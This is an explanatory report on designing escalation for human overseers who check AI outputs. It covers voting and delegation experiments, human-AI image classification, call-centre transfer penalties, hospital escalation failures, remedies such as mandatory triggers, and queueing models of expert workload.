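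Even a single overseer's judgement is worth recording when they escalate. If an overseer is right 60% of the time and an expert 70%, and they judge independently, their shared verdict is right 78% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the expert is right only 61% of the time, so the organiser might send those items to a second expert. The first expert has to decide before seeing the overseer's verdict, or the two judgements won't be independent.

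### Delegating and abstaining in the laboratory

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find the right balance between voting themselves and giving their vote to someone else. Liquid democracy is a voting system that lets people do either on any issue. The first experiment had 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. In each round, they voted in groups on which of two boxes held a prize. Groups of five had one expert and groups of fifteen had three.

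Each person received a message naming one box, along with the probability that the message was correct, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for non-experts. In some rounds, non-experts could delegate their vote to an expert. If there were three experts, the computer picked one at random. In other rounds, non-experts could abstain, which left the decision to those who voted.

If everyone uses these options as well as possible, non-experts in groups of five should delegate only when their message is less than about 54% reliable, which happens about a fifth of the time. In groups of fifteen they should delegate slightly less. They should abstain below about 58% in groups of either size, or 40% of the time. The resulting gains are small:

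| | Groups of 5 | Groups of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |

Mooers and colleagues prove that some delegation can always improve on everyone voting, provided the group has at least two non-experts and some of them may be close to guessing. Someone who is only guessing loses nothing by handing their vote to an expert. Abstention does not always help, because it may leave a tie that the guesser's vote would have settled, and a coin toss to break that tie is only as accurate as their guess.

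In the experiment, people delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as they should have, but abstained at close to the best rate. The difference between delegation and abstention was largest among people with good information. In groups of five, non-experts whose message was at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time and abstained 9% of the time. In groups of fifteen, they delegated 27% of the time and abstained 13% of the time.

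In three of four comparisons, groups that could delegate were less accurate than groups in which everyone voted. Groups that could abstain did as well as those groups or slightly better in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because the voting rules usually led to the same decision. Mooers and colleagues therefore simulated the experiment 100,000 times with participants drawn at random from the data, and compared the rules only on decisions where they disagreed. Having everyone vote beat delegation in about 70% of the simulations. In the most typical result for groups of five, delegation was right on 46% of the disputed decisions and having everyone vote was right on 54%. The two rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so delegation was roughly 2 percentage points less accurate overall.

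The simulations use the data more efficiently, but they cannot make up for a small sample. In groups of five, having everyone vote beat delegation in 85% of simulations based on one version of the experiment and 55% of those based on the other. The evidence that people delegated too often is much stronger than the evidence that doing so made their groups less accurate.

### A task without stated probabilities

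Overseers rarely know their exact chance of being right. In the second experiment, 550 online workers watched 300 dots move on a screen for one second. Most dots moved at random, but 3% or 5% moved together to the left or right. Participants reported the direction they thought they saw, then either voted or, depending on their group, delegated or abstained. The experts were those who had scored in the top fifth over the previous 40 rounds. Participants saw their own scores after a training stage, but nobody told them how likely they or the experts were to be right.

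People again delegated more often than they abstained, by more than two to one in groups of five and by 60% in groups of fifteen. Mooers and colleagues could not calculate the best rate for this task because it depends on what participants believed about each other. People's accuracy did not significantly predict whether they voted.

At the end, participants in the easier version estimated that they had been right 58% of the time, close to the true average of 59%. But they thought the experts had been right 71% of the time, when the true figure was 63%. Overrating the experts would make delegation more attractive, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between delegation and abstention, since delegation was still more common among people with similar beliefs.

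The table shows how often having everyone vote gave more accurate decisions than each alternative in the simulations.

| | Better than delegation | Better than abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, groups of 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Boxes, groups of 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Dots, groups of 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, groups of 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, one group of 125 | 95% | 48% |

The case against delegation is stronger in the dots experiment, particularly in the larger groups. Abstention did about as well as voting by all.

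### Why would naming an expert matter?

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people deciding whether to delegate compare themselves with the expert and forget about the other voters. Someone with a 55% message sees that the expert has a 70% one, and delegating seems obviously right. The option to abstain instead prompts people to consider who will vote if they don't, which includes other non-experts who may know no more than they do. People may also underestimate how much a group loses when it replaces many independent opinions with a few.

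People abstained about as often as they should have, whereas they would have abstained too little if they had avoided it because abstaining looks cowardly and delegating looks responsible. There was also little sign that people changed their behaviour after learning how many others had delegated in the previous round, as they should have if they were delegating to outweigh badly informed colleagues who insist on voting.

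Mooers and colleagues offer their explanation as a conjecture. Delegating and abstaining differ in effect as well as in name, so the experiments can't show how much the name matters. A better test would compare two buttons with the same effect, one labelled "Give my vote to the expert" and the other "Don't use my vote; count the expert's twice".

If the explanation is right, overseers will use a "Send to a pharmacist" button more than an "I cannot judge this" button. That could be an advantage when one overseer decides alone, because the overseer should then compare themselves with the expert. But the comparison leaves out the expert's fee. In the earlier pharmacist example, overseers who relied on it would escalate whenever they were less than 95% sure, when the right threshold was 75%.

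### Abstaining to let an expert decide

Economists have tested whether poorly informed people abstain when they should. The theory of the *swing voter's curse* says they should abstain because an uninformed vote changes the result only when the other votes are nearly even, and it may then cancel out the vote of someone who knows the answer. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2009) found that people behaved as if they understood this. They didn't adjust fully, but turnout and the quality of group decisions closely followed the theory. Some voters in these experiments knew the right answer for certain, which makes it easier to see why a person who knows nothing should abstain.

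The choice is harder when the expert can also be wrong. In *Let the Experts Decide?*, Morton and Tyran (2008) had 141 people in Copenhagen vote in groups of three on which box held a prize. Everyone knew how reliable each member's information was.

| Reliability of the three members' information | Accuracy if all vote | Accuracy if only one expert votes | Abstention by the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|
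| 90%, 65%, 65% | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| 83%, 79%, 79% | 90% | 83% | 42% |
| 83%, 83%, 79% | 91% | 83% | 32% |

In the first row, the less informed members were right to abstain. In the second row, they were almost as good as the expert and abstaining hurt the group, but they still abstained 42% of the time.

The last row shows a clearer mistake. The two experts nearly always voted, so the third person's vote mattered only when the experts disagreed. If the third person abstained then, a coin flip decided the outcome, although that person's own vote would have been right 79% of the time.

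When all three members had information that was 79% accurate, they abstained only 6% of the time. Many people therefore seem to have abstained because their group included an expert, even though the expert's information was only four percentage points more accurate than theirs. The groups with equal information had already played the other versions, so practice may explain some of the difference. But other participants, who began with equal information that was 65% accurate, abstained only 7% of the time.

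These results complicate the idea that people abstain well but delegate badly. In a group of three, two people who abstain leave the decision to the expert, so abstaining may have brought the expert to mind almost as clearly as a button marked "delegate" would. In Mooers and colleagues' larger groups, abstaining left the decision to a mix of people whose reliability the abstainer didn't know.

In *Corruption in Committees*, Morton and Tyran (2015) found that non-experts were significantly less likely to abstain when the experts might be corrupt. Overseers might likewise be less willing to escalate to a specialist employed by the company that built the AI.

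### Do people know which decisions to hand over?

In the voting experiment with boxes, participants knew how reliable their information was. When people don't know this, they have to judge for themselves which questions they will get wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied this with people who could hand image classification to an AI. They concluded that people delegated badly because they couldn't assess their own abilities, not because they disliked AI.

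An earlier working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), contains the detailed results. Online workers classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten categories for each. Some could click a button to let the AI answer instead. They knew how accurate the AI was, and earned 5 cents for each correct answer, whether they or the AI gave it.

| Who classified the images | Accuracy |
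|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI alone | 77.0% |
| An AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the work | 89.9% |

The small improvement from letting people delegate was not statistically significant. On average, people would have earned 15 cents more by delegating every image. The AI did much better when it handed people the images on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average human accuracy. Jain and colleagues likewise sent online workers the sentences that an AI rater had rated with low confidence.

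Someone who knew exactly which images they would get wrong could have delegated only those and reached 89.9%. They would have fallen short of 100% because the AI also got some of those images wrong. The table's figures imply that it was right on about 64% of them, compared with 77% of all images.

In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues asked people to rate how certain they were about each image on a scale of 1 to 4. On the images they kept, people were right 43% of the time at level 1, 52% at level 2, 68% at level 3 and 87% at level 4. They therefore had some idea when they were likely to be wrong, but they delegated only 13% of images.

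The researchers advised another group to keep an image only if they were at level 4. Delegation rose to 34%, which suggests people were willing to use the AI. But accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the software delegated every image rated below 4, accuracy reached 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone.

The rule couldn't help more because people misjudged how difficult the hard images were. People were less certain about harder images as long as at least 70% of people could classify them. Below 70%, certainty was almost unrelated to difficulty, so people found an image that most got wrong about as easy as one that most got right.

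Feedback didn't help either. In a later experiment, a group that saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% in a group without feedback. At least half the people in each group delegated no more than one image in 100, although both groups were right only a little over half the time. Accuracy was far higher in the first experiment, so many of these workers may have been paying little attention, which makes this a weak test of feedback.

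### Beliefs about the one who takes over

Even people who know their own limits can hand over the wrong decisions if they misjudge the other party. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people did three kinds of task with a simulated AI. The AI was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. For each item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer.

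People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. According to Biswas and colleagues, beliefs about the AI mattered more. Their estimates imply that rating the AI's accuracy 20 points higher went with about 1.5 times the odds of delegating, while being 20 points more confident in oneself went with odds about a quarter lower. The two effects differ only modestly in size, so an organiser would need to correct people's misjudgements of both the AI and themselves.

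People also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, although its accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in another. Within a task, people adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence justified.

The same might happen with human experts. After a pharmacist has answered ten questions about drug interactions well, an overseer may trust the pharmacist too much on a question about surgery. Showing overseers an expert's record in each field could help, although this experiment suggests they would be slow to act on it.

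### Why the rates differ

The studies seem to contradict each other, since people delegated too many decisions when they voted in groups and too few when they classified images. Cost can't explain the difference, because delegating was free in both cases. Not knowing the probabilities can't fully explain it either, since people in the dots experiment delegated readily without knowing their own accuracy.

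The best rate of delegation differs between the tasks. A group of five can benefit from only a little delegation, because each transferred vote removes an independent opinion. In the image task nobody else was voting, so delegating an image lost only the person's own answer. Delegating a third of decisions would therefore be too much in the group task but reasonable in the image task.

The tasks probably also differ in how easily people notice that they are unsure. Anyone who sees 300 dots for one second knows that they are unsure, but a dog in a photograph can look familiar to someone who then names the wrong breed. A fluent AI answer about heart drugs is more like the photograph, because the overseer may read every sentence without noticing that they lack the knowledge to check it.

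When one overseer checks each item and can escalate to a human specialist, the situation is most like the image task, because the overseer has no stated probability of being right and the specialist's judgement entirely replaces theirs. The image results suggest that these overseers will miss many of their errors, though people may feel differently about handing work to a human specialist than to an AI. Escalation also costs the organiser money, so it is wasteful to send the specialist answers that the overseer had judged correctly. Overseers can do this too often while still escalating too few of their errors. Charging them for escalating might reduce the needless cases, but it would not help them spot their errors.

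The voting experiments are a better guide when several overseers judge each item, as they often do in data labelling. An organiser could let overseers abstain, then count the remaining votes and send only close results to an expert. This keeps more independent opinions than letting each overseer delegate their vote, but the benefit shrinks if most overseers trust the same model.

Organisers could also tell overseers how often they have been right on similar gold questions. People in the boxes experiment delegated less as their stated reliability rose, so they paid attention to such numbers. An office manager who learns that they judge 60% of answers about drug doses correctly, while the pharmacist judges 95% correctly, has a good reason to escalate those answers. But the manager can't tell from a topic average which of two equally familiar-looking answers is wrong.

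## What happens when each escalation carries a penalty?

Penalising overseers for escalating should discourage needless escalations, but it may also deter some that are worth the penalty. The most detailed evidence comes from call centres, where an agent can either try to solve a customer's problem or transfer the customer to a specialist. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) begins with the call centre of a bank with about 3 million customers. In late 2017 its managers noticed that agents differed widely in how often they transferred calls about access to online banking, with individual rates ranging from 3.8% to 36.9%.

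In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts. Hathaway (2022) explains the scoring in an article for call-centre managers. Each call started at 80 points. Agents earned up to 20 more if they solved or transferred it in less than 85% of the average time, and lost 20 for any transfer. A quick transfer could therefore earn 80 points, the same as a slow solution, while a slow transfer earned 60. The bank's managers wanted agents to solve short problems themselves and pass on long ones early.

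The median agent's transfer rate fell from 13.6% in the six months before the change to 8.9% in the six months after, and it stayed lower for well over a year. Rates above the 85th percentile did not show the same drop, so the scorecard seems to have had the least effect on the agents who transferred most.

A fall from 13.6% to 8.9% means 47 fewer transfers per 1,000 calls. Agents may have solved those 47 problems themselves, or kept customers on the line and failed to help them. The transfer rate would be the same either way. No group of agents kept the old scorecard, so new staff or easier problems could also explain part of the fall. In the article for managers, Hathaway calls the change "pretty effective", but the research paper warns that transfer rates may have fallen too far. An organiser who penalises escalations and then sees fewer of them faces the same uncertainty, unless experts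 check some of the items that overseers kept.

### A game with known odds

Hathaway and colleagues tested how people respond to a charge when the best choice is known. They had 273 online participants play a call-centre agent. Each request was equally likely to need one attempt or two. The first attempt took 10 units of time. If it failed, the participant could make a second attempt, which always worked but took longer, or transfer the request and start on a new one. Each solution earned 100 points, worth 10 cents. A transfer earned nothing, and in some conditions it incurred a 10-point penalty. Participants had 200 units of time in each of two paid rounds.

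Because time was limited, the best strategy was the one that earned the most points per unit of time. The *transfer return* is the percentage by which always transferring after a failed first attempt beats always making the second attempt. If the second attempt takes t units and a transfer costs c points,

transfer return = [(50 − c/2)/10] ÷ [100/(10 + t/2)] − 1.

Suppose t is 30 and c is 10. A participant who always transfers spends 10 units of time on each request, earning 100 points on half of them and losing 10 on the other half. That averages 45 points per request, or 4.5 per unit of time. A participant who never transfers earns 100 points on every request, but spends 10 units on half of them and 40 on the other half. That averages 25 units per request, or 4 points per unit. The transfer return is 4.5/4 − 1 = 12.5%, so participants should transfer.

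Without a charge, a second attempt of 25 units gives the same 12.5% return. Hathaway and colleagues could therefore compare people who faced a charge with people who didn't, when both had the same financial reason to transfer.

| Length of second attempt | Charge | Transfer return | Best choice | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 25.0% | Transfer | 68% |
| 35 | 10 | 23.8% | Transfer | 66% |
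| 25 | 0 | 12.5% | Transfer | 65% |
| 30 | 10 | 12.5% | Transfer | 55% |
| 20 | 10 | −10.0% | Continue | 29% |
| 15 | 0 | −12.5% | Continue | 36% |
| 15 | 10 | −21.3% | Continue | 26% |

When transferring was better by 12.5%, people transferred 65% of the time without a charge and 55% of the time with one. When continuing was better by a similar margin, they transferred 36% and 29% of the time. Each condition had only about 40 people, so either gap could be due to chance. But in a statistical model of all seven conditions, the charge lowered transfers by an estimated 14.4 percentage points when neither option was better. The estimated effect shrank to 2 points when transferring was better by about 24%, probably because the right choice was more obvious.

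According to the model's estimates, the presence of a charge reduced transfers about as much as a 12-percentage-point fall in the transfer return would have. With a second attempt of 30 units, the 10-point charge also lowers the return itself by 12.5 percentage points, from 25% to 12.5%. People therefore behaved roughly as if the charge were 20 points. Halving the charge might not correct this. Hathaway and colleagues tested only one size of charge, and if people react more to the existence of a charge than to its size, they might avoid a 5-point charge almost as much.

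People may seem to overreact to the charge partly because they underreact to time. Without a charge, lengthening the second attempt from 25 to 30 units doubled the return from transferring but raised transfers by only 3 points. Adding the charge then brought the return back to its original level, and transfers fell by 13 points. But people responded more to time once there was a charge, and lengthening the second attempt from 30 to 35 units raised transfers by 11 points.

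People made the better choice about as often with the charge (67.1% of the time) as without it (65.6%). Without a charge, they were about as likely to transfer when they should have continued as to continue when they should have transferred. With a charge, they made fewer needless transfers but missed more worthwhile ones. In AI oversight, missing a worthwhile transfer can let a wrong answer through, so a charge could increase harm even if people make good decisions just as often.

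### Why did people overreact?

The drop in transfers remained after the researchers allowed for loss aversion, an obvious explanation because the charge takes away points that people already have. More loss-averse people tended to transfer less when there was a charge, but the correlation was weak (−0.22) and fell just short of statistical significance. Models that discounted later earnings fitted the data less well, which is evidence against the idea that people focused on the immediate charge and gave too little weight to later earnings.

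Hathaway and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people simplify a complicated decision by avoiding whatever carries a penalty. The smaller gap in the more obvious condition supports this. But complexity alone is unlikely to be the reason, because a different complication caused no such bias in a second experiment.

In that experiment, 121 people played without a charge. When no new request was waiting, a participant who transferred a request had to sit idle for 10 units, which made transferring less worthwhile.

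| Length of second attempt | Transfer return, request waiting | Transfer rate | Transfer return, none waiting | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 25.0% | 72% | 11.1% | 68% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 65% | −5.6% | 40% |
| 15 | −3.6% | 34% | −25.0% | 11% |

With a second attempt of 30 units, the best strategy was to transfer only when another request was waiting, and people moved towards it. They still made many mistakes, but once the researchers controlled for the return from transferring, the queue had no significant separate effect. An organiser might therefore do better to show overseers how many outputs are waiting for them than to adjust the charge for escalating.

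### Penalties and poor self-knowledge together

Participants in these experiments knew the odds, and skill played no part, so their reluctance to transfer must have come from the penalty rather than from overrating their ability. In the image experiment by Fügener and colleagues, by contrast, delegating carried no penalty, and the problem was that people misjudged which images they would get wrong.

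A novice overseer who is penalized for each escalation would probably miss many of their own errors and also hesitate to escalate some of the cases they doubted. Suppose the penalty makes Carla and Dan, the overseers who differ only in how well they spot their errors, each drop a random half of their escalations.

| | Errors escalated without a charge | Errors escalated with a charge | Organiser's loss |
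|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 24 of 30 | 12 of 30 | $388 |
| Dan | 6 of 30 | 3 of 30 | $50 |

The penalty does more damage with Carla because her doubts are more valuable. The real loss might be smaller, since people in the call-centre game overreacted mainly when the two choices were close. But novices may see few cases as obvious. An office manager, for example, may feel the same slight doubt about a harmless rounding error in a drug dose as about a dangerous one.

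### When asking for help costs reputation

Overseers can also lose standing by escalating, even when escalating is free. Chandrasekhar, Golub and Yang (2019), in *Signaling, Shame, and Silence in Social Learning*, measured such an effect in a field experiment with 1,247 people in 70 Indian villages. Participants guessed which of two boxes held a prize with an expected value of more than a day's wage. They could rely on their own clues or visit a named person within three days to get more.

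In some villages, Chandrasekhar and colleagues let chance determine how many clues people started with. In others, people who did better on a reasoning test started with more, so asking for help suggested a low score. Low scorers were 55% less likely to ask in these villages than in the others, even with the same number of clues and the same help on offer. They gave up a better chance at the prize, apparently to avoid looking less able.

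People also asked less when asking would reveal nothing new about their ability. In villages where chance determined the clues, telling the adviser a person's low score in advance made that person 65% less likely to ask. Chandrasekhar and colleagues call this *shame*, as opposed to the fear of revealing low ability. Shame was the main obstacle between friends and members of the same caste, while strangers mostly feared revealing low ability. An online labeller who never meets the pharmacist may feel little of either, but an office manager who escalates to a colleague in the same office could feel both.

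Hospitals have similar problems with escalation. *'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2009) describes trainees who were reluctant to ask for help unless they thought it absolutely necessary. Some trainees take their questions to nurses or other trainees to keep their credibility with supervisors. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on trainee doctors, reports that trainees worry about losing trust, autonomy or reputation if they call a senior inappropriately.

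But trainees may also fail to call because they don't see the need. *Communication practices on 4 Harvard surgical services* (2009) examined 80 critical events, such as a patient's sudden deterioration. Trainee surgeons did not tell the senior surgeon about 26 of them. The trainees thought 61 of the 80 events could be handled safely without a senior, yet in 18 of the 54 cases where they did talk to one, the conversation changed the patient's treatment. Trainees reported that every senior they contacted was receptive. The researchers therefore attribute the missing calls more to trainees' judgement of what was necessary than to hostility from seniors.

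People sometimes fail to escalate even when the criteria are clear. Shearer, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?*, checked 570 patients in four Melbourne hospitals on one day. Staff were supposed to call an emergency team if a patient met criteria such as a pulse above 130. They didn't call for 10 of the 23 patients who met the criteria.

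The researchers then interviewed 91 staff involved in missed or late calls before emergencies such as cardiac arrests. Most of them had recognised the danger: 69% knew that the patient met the criteria, and 76% were quite or very concerned. The answers of 83 of them shed some light on why they did not call:

| Answer | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| The situation was under control on the ward | 54% |
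| Ward staff should be able to manage by themselves | About 40% |
| Intensive care was already involved but had no bed | 30% |
| Doctors would react negatively to a call | 27% |
| Nurses would react negatively to a call | 13% |
| They were too junior to call | 1% |

Some staff feared a hostile reaction, but the belief that the ward was coping was more common. The two are hard to separate, because people who feel they ought to manage alone have a motive to believe they are managing. Staff also knew that the patient had since had an emergency, which may have affected their memories.

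Late calls are common elsewhere. In *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (2025), Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues studied 3,214 emergency calls at a Swiss hospital. Half of the patients had met the criteria for a call at some point in the 24 hours before it was made. Each hour of delay was associated with 3% higher odds of death within 30 days, though differences between the patients might explain some of this. In *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (2016), Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues report that the team was not called in time in 22.1% of 285 activations at a Portuguese hospital.

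### Which remedies deal with which cause?

Overseers may escalate too little because of a charge, because they fear for their standing or because they don't see the need. The evidence so far suggests that the main remedies would affect these causes differently:

| Remedy | Aversion to a charge | Fear for standing | Not seeing the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
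| Free allowance | Removes it until the allowance runs out | Little effect | No effect |
| Anonymous escalation | No effect | Should reduce it | No effect |
| Mandatory triggers | Removes it if these cases are free | Should reduce it | Helps if the warning sign is visible |
| Feedback | Little effect | Could help or harm | May help |

Even without a charge, overseers earn less by escalating than by answering correctly. In the call-centre game, a transfer without a charge earned nothing and a solution earned 100 points, and people showed no general bias towards transferring. The simple payment rule gives overseers the same kind of incentive, because they earn 7.5 cents for escalating and 10 cents for a correct verdict.

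An organiser could pay the same amounts by crediting 10 cents for every item, then deducting 2.5 cents for escalating and 10 cents for an error. Overseers would probably escalate less under this version because it presents escalation as a loss. Hathaway and colleagues did not compare two wordings of the same payments, but that experiment would be cheap to run.

**A free allowance.** An organiser who needs to limit the expert's workload could make the first 20 escalations in every 100 items free and charge for the rest. The call-centre experiments did not include such an allowance. An allowance would avoid a visible charge on most escalations, but overseers might save their free escalations, then use the remainder on items they could have judged. A batch of unusually hard items would also exhaust the allowance early. Carla would run out after 20 of her 34 escalations. A monthly allowance would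 even out some of these differences.

**Anonymous escalation.** Chandrasekhar and colleagues suggest private channels, such as a telephone hotline that farmers can call without their neighbours knowing. In AI oversight, the organiser could hide the overseer's name from the expert but keep a record of it for gold questions and audits. The organiser could also send the expert some items at random, so that receiving one doesn't imply the overseer couldn't judge it. Overseers' scores on gold questions should also stay private, because people in the villages asked less when the adviser already knew their low score.

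**Mandatory triggers.** The most promising figures come from the same Harvard hospitals, where a policy required trainees to contact the senior surgeon after certain events, such as a cardiac arrest, an unplanned blood transfusion or a medication error that needed treatment. According to MDedge's *Explicit Guidelines Improve Resident-Attending Communication*, the share of critical events that trainees did not pass on fell from 26 of 80 to 1 of 47. Because the policy requires the call, a trainee also admits no weakness by making it.

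The additional calls seem to have been useful. *A policy-based intervention for the reduction of communication breakdowns* (Arriaga, Elbardissi and Regenbogen, 2011) found that conversations with seniors still changed the patient's treatment about a third of the time. If trainees had previously left out only trivial cases, this share should have fallen. Like the bank's figures, these come from a before-and-after comparison, but they also measure whether the calls mattered.

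The Melbourne hospitals also had written criteria, but staff often didn't follow them. In *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score*, a review of 144 serious adverse events at one hospital found full compliance with the escalation protocol in only 12. Compliance was probably better in general, because these cases had all gone badly. The Harvard policy may have worked better because it came with training and asked trainees to call a senior they already worked with, whereas the Melbourne staff had to call an outside team.

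An advantage of AI oversight is that software can apply many triggers automatically. It could send an item to the expert whenever an answer recommends a drug dose, a command deletes data or an overseer states a confidence below the threshold. But triggers that are too broad waste the expert's time. If a correct decision is worth $50 and a pharmacist who never errs charges $10 per item, a trigger is worthwhile only if overseers would otherwise get more than one in five of the items it escalates wrong. High-stakes decisions can justify a trigger at a much lower error rate.

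*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper on services with several tiers of staff, argues that letting an algorithm decide removes the distortion caused by incentives but loses cues that only a person can pick up. Overseers should therefore still be able to escalate without a listed reason. At the Swiss hospital, staff could call the emergency team because they were worried, and about 30% of calls were made for this reason. A third of those patients went on to intensive or intermediate care, compared with 56% of the others. Limiting staff to the listed signs could have delayed help for many patients who needed it.

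Feedback after each case might change trainees' view of which calls are necessary, for example if they learn that a senior changes the plan a third of the time. Without such feedback, they can wrongly conclude from experience that not calling is safe. Only one of the 23 Melbourne patients who met the criteria had a serious adverse event, so staff who didn't call usually saw no harm come of it. Someone overseeing a model that is right 98% of the time would likewise usually see no harm from not escalating.

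Giving overseers feedback only on the items they escalate could make them even more reluctant to escalate. Suppose they escalate 20 answers they had been inclined to approve, and the pharmacist confirms 15 and corrects 5. The corrections are worth $250 and the pharmacist's fees come to $200, so the organiser gains $50, but the overseers may feel that they wasted the pharmacist's time on the other 15. The tone of the feedback also matters, since trainees ask less often when a senior has complained about earlier calls. In the image experiment, feedback did not increase delegation, though that was a weak test.

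Overseers also need to hear about answers they should have escalated but didn't. The expert sees unescalated answers only if the organiser sends a sample of them for checking.

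## How do too few and too many escalations affect the work an oversight team gets through?

If an organiser makes escalation easy, the expert may receive more cases than they can handle. *Over-escalation*, sending the expert cases that the overseer should have kept, creates a queue. *Under-escalation*, keeping cases that should have gone to the expert, lets wrong verdicts through, and no queue forms to alert anyone. A team can over-escalate some cases while under-escalating others.

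### A queue for one expert

Suppose non-expert overseers check 100 AI outputs an hour and escalate some of them to one expert. The expert needs five minutes per case on average, so they can settle 12 an hour. The simplest queue formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that most are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution), and that the expert takes them in order. If λ cases arrive per hour and the expert can settle μ, the average time from escalation to verdict, in hours, is

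1/(μ − λ).

At 5% escalation, this is 1/(12 − 5) = 1/7 of an hour, or about 9 minutes.

| Share escalated | Share of time the expert is busy | Average time to a verdict | Verdicts per hour from the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 9 minutes | 100 |
| 8% | 67% | 15 minutes | 100 |
| 10% | 83% | 30 minutes | 100 |
| 11% | 92% | 1 hour | 100 |
| 15% | 100% | Grows without limit | 97 |

Going from 10% to 11% doubles the time to a verdict, even though the expert still has some free time, because cases arrive in bunches and the expert can't work ahead during quiet spells. If cases came at perfectly regular intervals and each took exactly five minutes, nobody would wait at 11%. The hour is a long-run average, and an expert who starts each morning with an empty queue would not reach it in one day.

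When overseers escalate 15% of outputs, three more cases arrive each hour than the expert can settle, leaving 24 unsettled after an eight-hour day. Throughput, the number of outputs that receive a final verdict per hour, falls only from 100 to 97, because the overseers still settle 85 themselves. An organiser who watches only throughput could easily overlook the backlog.

### Too many escalations and too few at once

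Suppose that 20 of the 100 outputs are too hard for the overseers. They escalate half of these and a tenth of the 80 easy ones, so the expert receives 18 cases an hour, 10 hard and 8 easy, but can settle only 12. The expert settles about 7 of the hard ones, the other 3 join the backlog, and the overseers guess at the 10 hard ones they did not escalate.

The organiser could shift overseers' confidence threshold by asking them to escalate more or less readily. Alternatively, the organiser could try to make them better at telling which cases to escalate, for example by training them to spot the signs of a hard case.

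| Overseers | Hard cases escalated | Easy cases escalated | Total | Hard cases missed | Expert's queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 8 | 18 | 10 | Grows by 6 an hour |
| Escalate more readily | 15 | 22 | 37 | 5 | Grows by 25 an hour |
| Escalate less readily | 5 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 12 minutes to a verdict |
| Discriminate better | 12 | 2 | 14 | 8 | Grows by 2 an hour |

These figures assume that overseers' doubts about easy and hard items follow two bell curves of equal width. A random hard item raises more doubt than a random easy one 94% of the time for the overseers who are better at telling the two apart, and 82% of the time for the others.

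Changing the threshold for escalation can shorten the queue only if the team misses more hard cases. Better discrimination between hard and easy cases can shorten the queue and reduce misses, but it can't clear the queue alone, because even perfect overseers would escalate all 20 hard cases. If the overseers who discriminate better also escalated slightly less readily, they would send the expert about 10 hard cases and 1 easy one. The expert could then keep up, verdicts would take about an hour on average, and the team would miss 10 hard cases, no more than before.

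A second expert would cut the average time to a verdict for the original 18 cases to 11 minutes, but the overseers would still miss 10 hard cases. The experts' spare time would do little to reduce that number. To catch 2 more hard cases, overseers who are no better than before at telling hard cases from easy ones would also have to send about 4 more easy cases, and together these would overload both experts.

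### The best referral rate and how to pay for it

Shumsky and Pinker worked out how often a gatekeeper should refer customers to a specialist. In their model, the gatekeeper diagnoses each problem, then treats or refers it, and treatment is less likely to work on more complex problems. The best referral rate depends on how expensive failures are and how many problems are complex.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose an attempt costs g, a specialist costs s, and a failed attempt costs an extra m before the case goes to the specialist anyway. If the attempt has probability f of succeeding, the gatekeeper should make it when

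g + (1 − f) × (s + m) < s,

or when f is above (g + m)/(s + m). With g = $1, s = $10 and m = $5, the gatekeeper should try anything with at least a 40% chance of success. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best referral rate is 40%. Another 18% of cases reach the specialist after a failed attempt, so the specialist's workload is considerably larger than the referral rate suggests.

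Call-centre customers usually complain if their problems remain unsolved. But when an overseer approves a wrong answer about heart drugs, the expert may never see that answer, and the organiser bears the full loss from the error. The threshold for AI oversight therefore has to be higher, as with the 75% in the pharmacist example.

In Shumsky and Pinker's model, the firm can pay one bonus for each customer diagnosed and another for each customer successfully treated. To see why both might matter, suppose an overseer needs one minute to read an item and three more to judge it. They would judge 95% of the easy half of the items correctly and 60% of the hard half. Each correct verdict earns 10 cents, and the organiser wants them to escalate the hard half.

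| Pay for each item read | Judge everything | Judge only the easy half | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 1.94 cents a minute | 1.90 | 0 |
| 1 cent | 2.19 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 10 cents | 4.44 | 5.90 | 10.00 |

With no pay for reading, the overseer earns most by judging everything, because a hard case might still bring in 10 cents. Paying 1 cent per item read makes it worthwhile to escalate the hard case and move on to the next item. At 10 cents per item, the overseer earns most by escalating everything. In this example, any amount between about 0.25 and 3.2 cents gives the right incentive.

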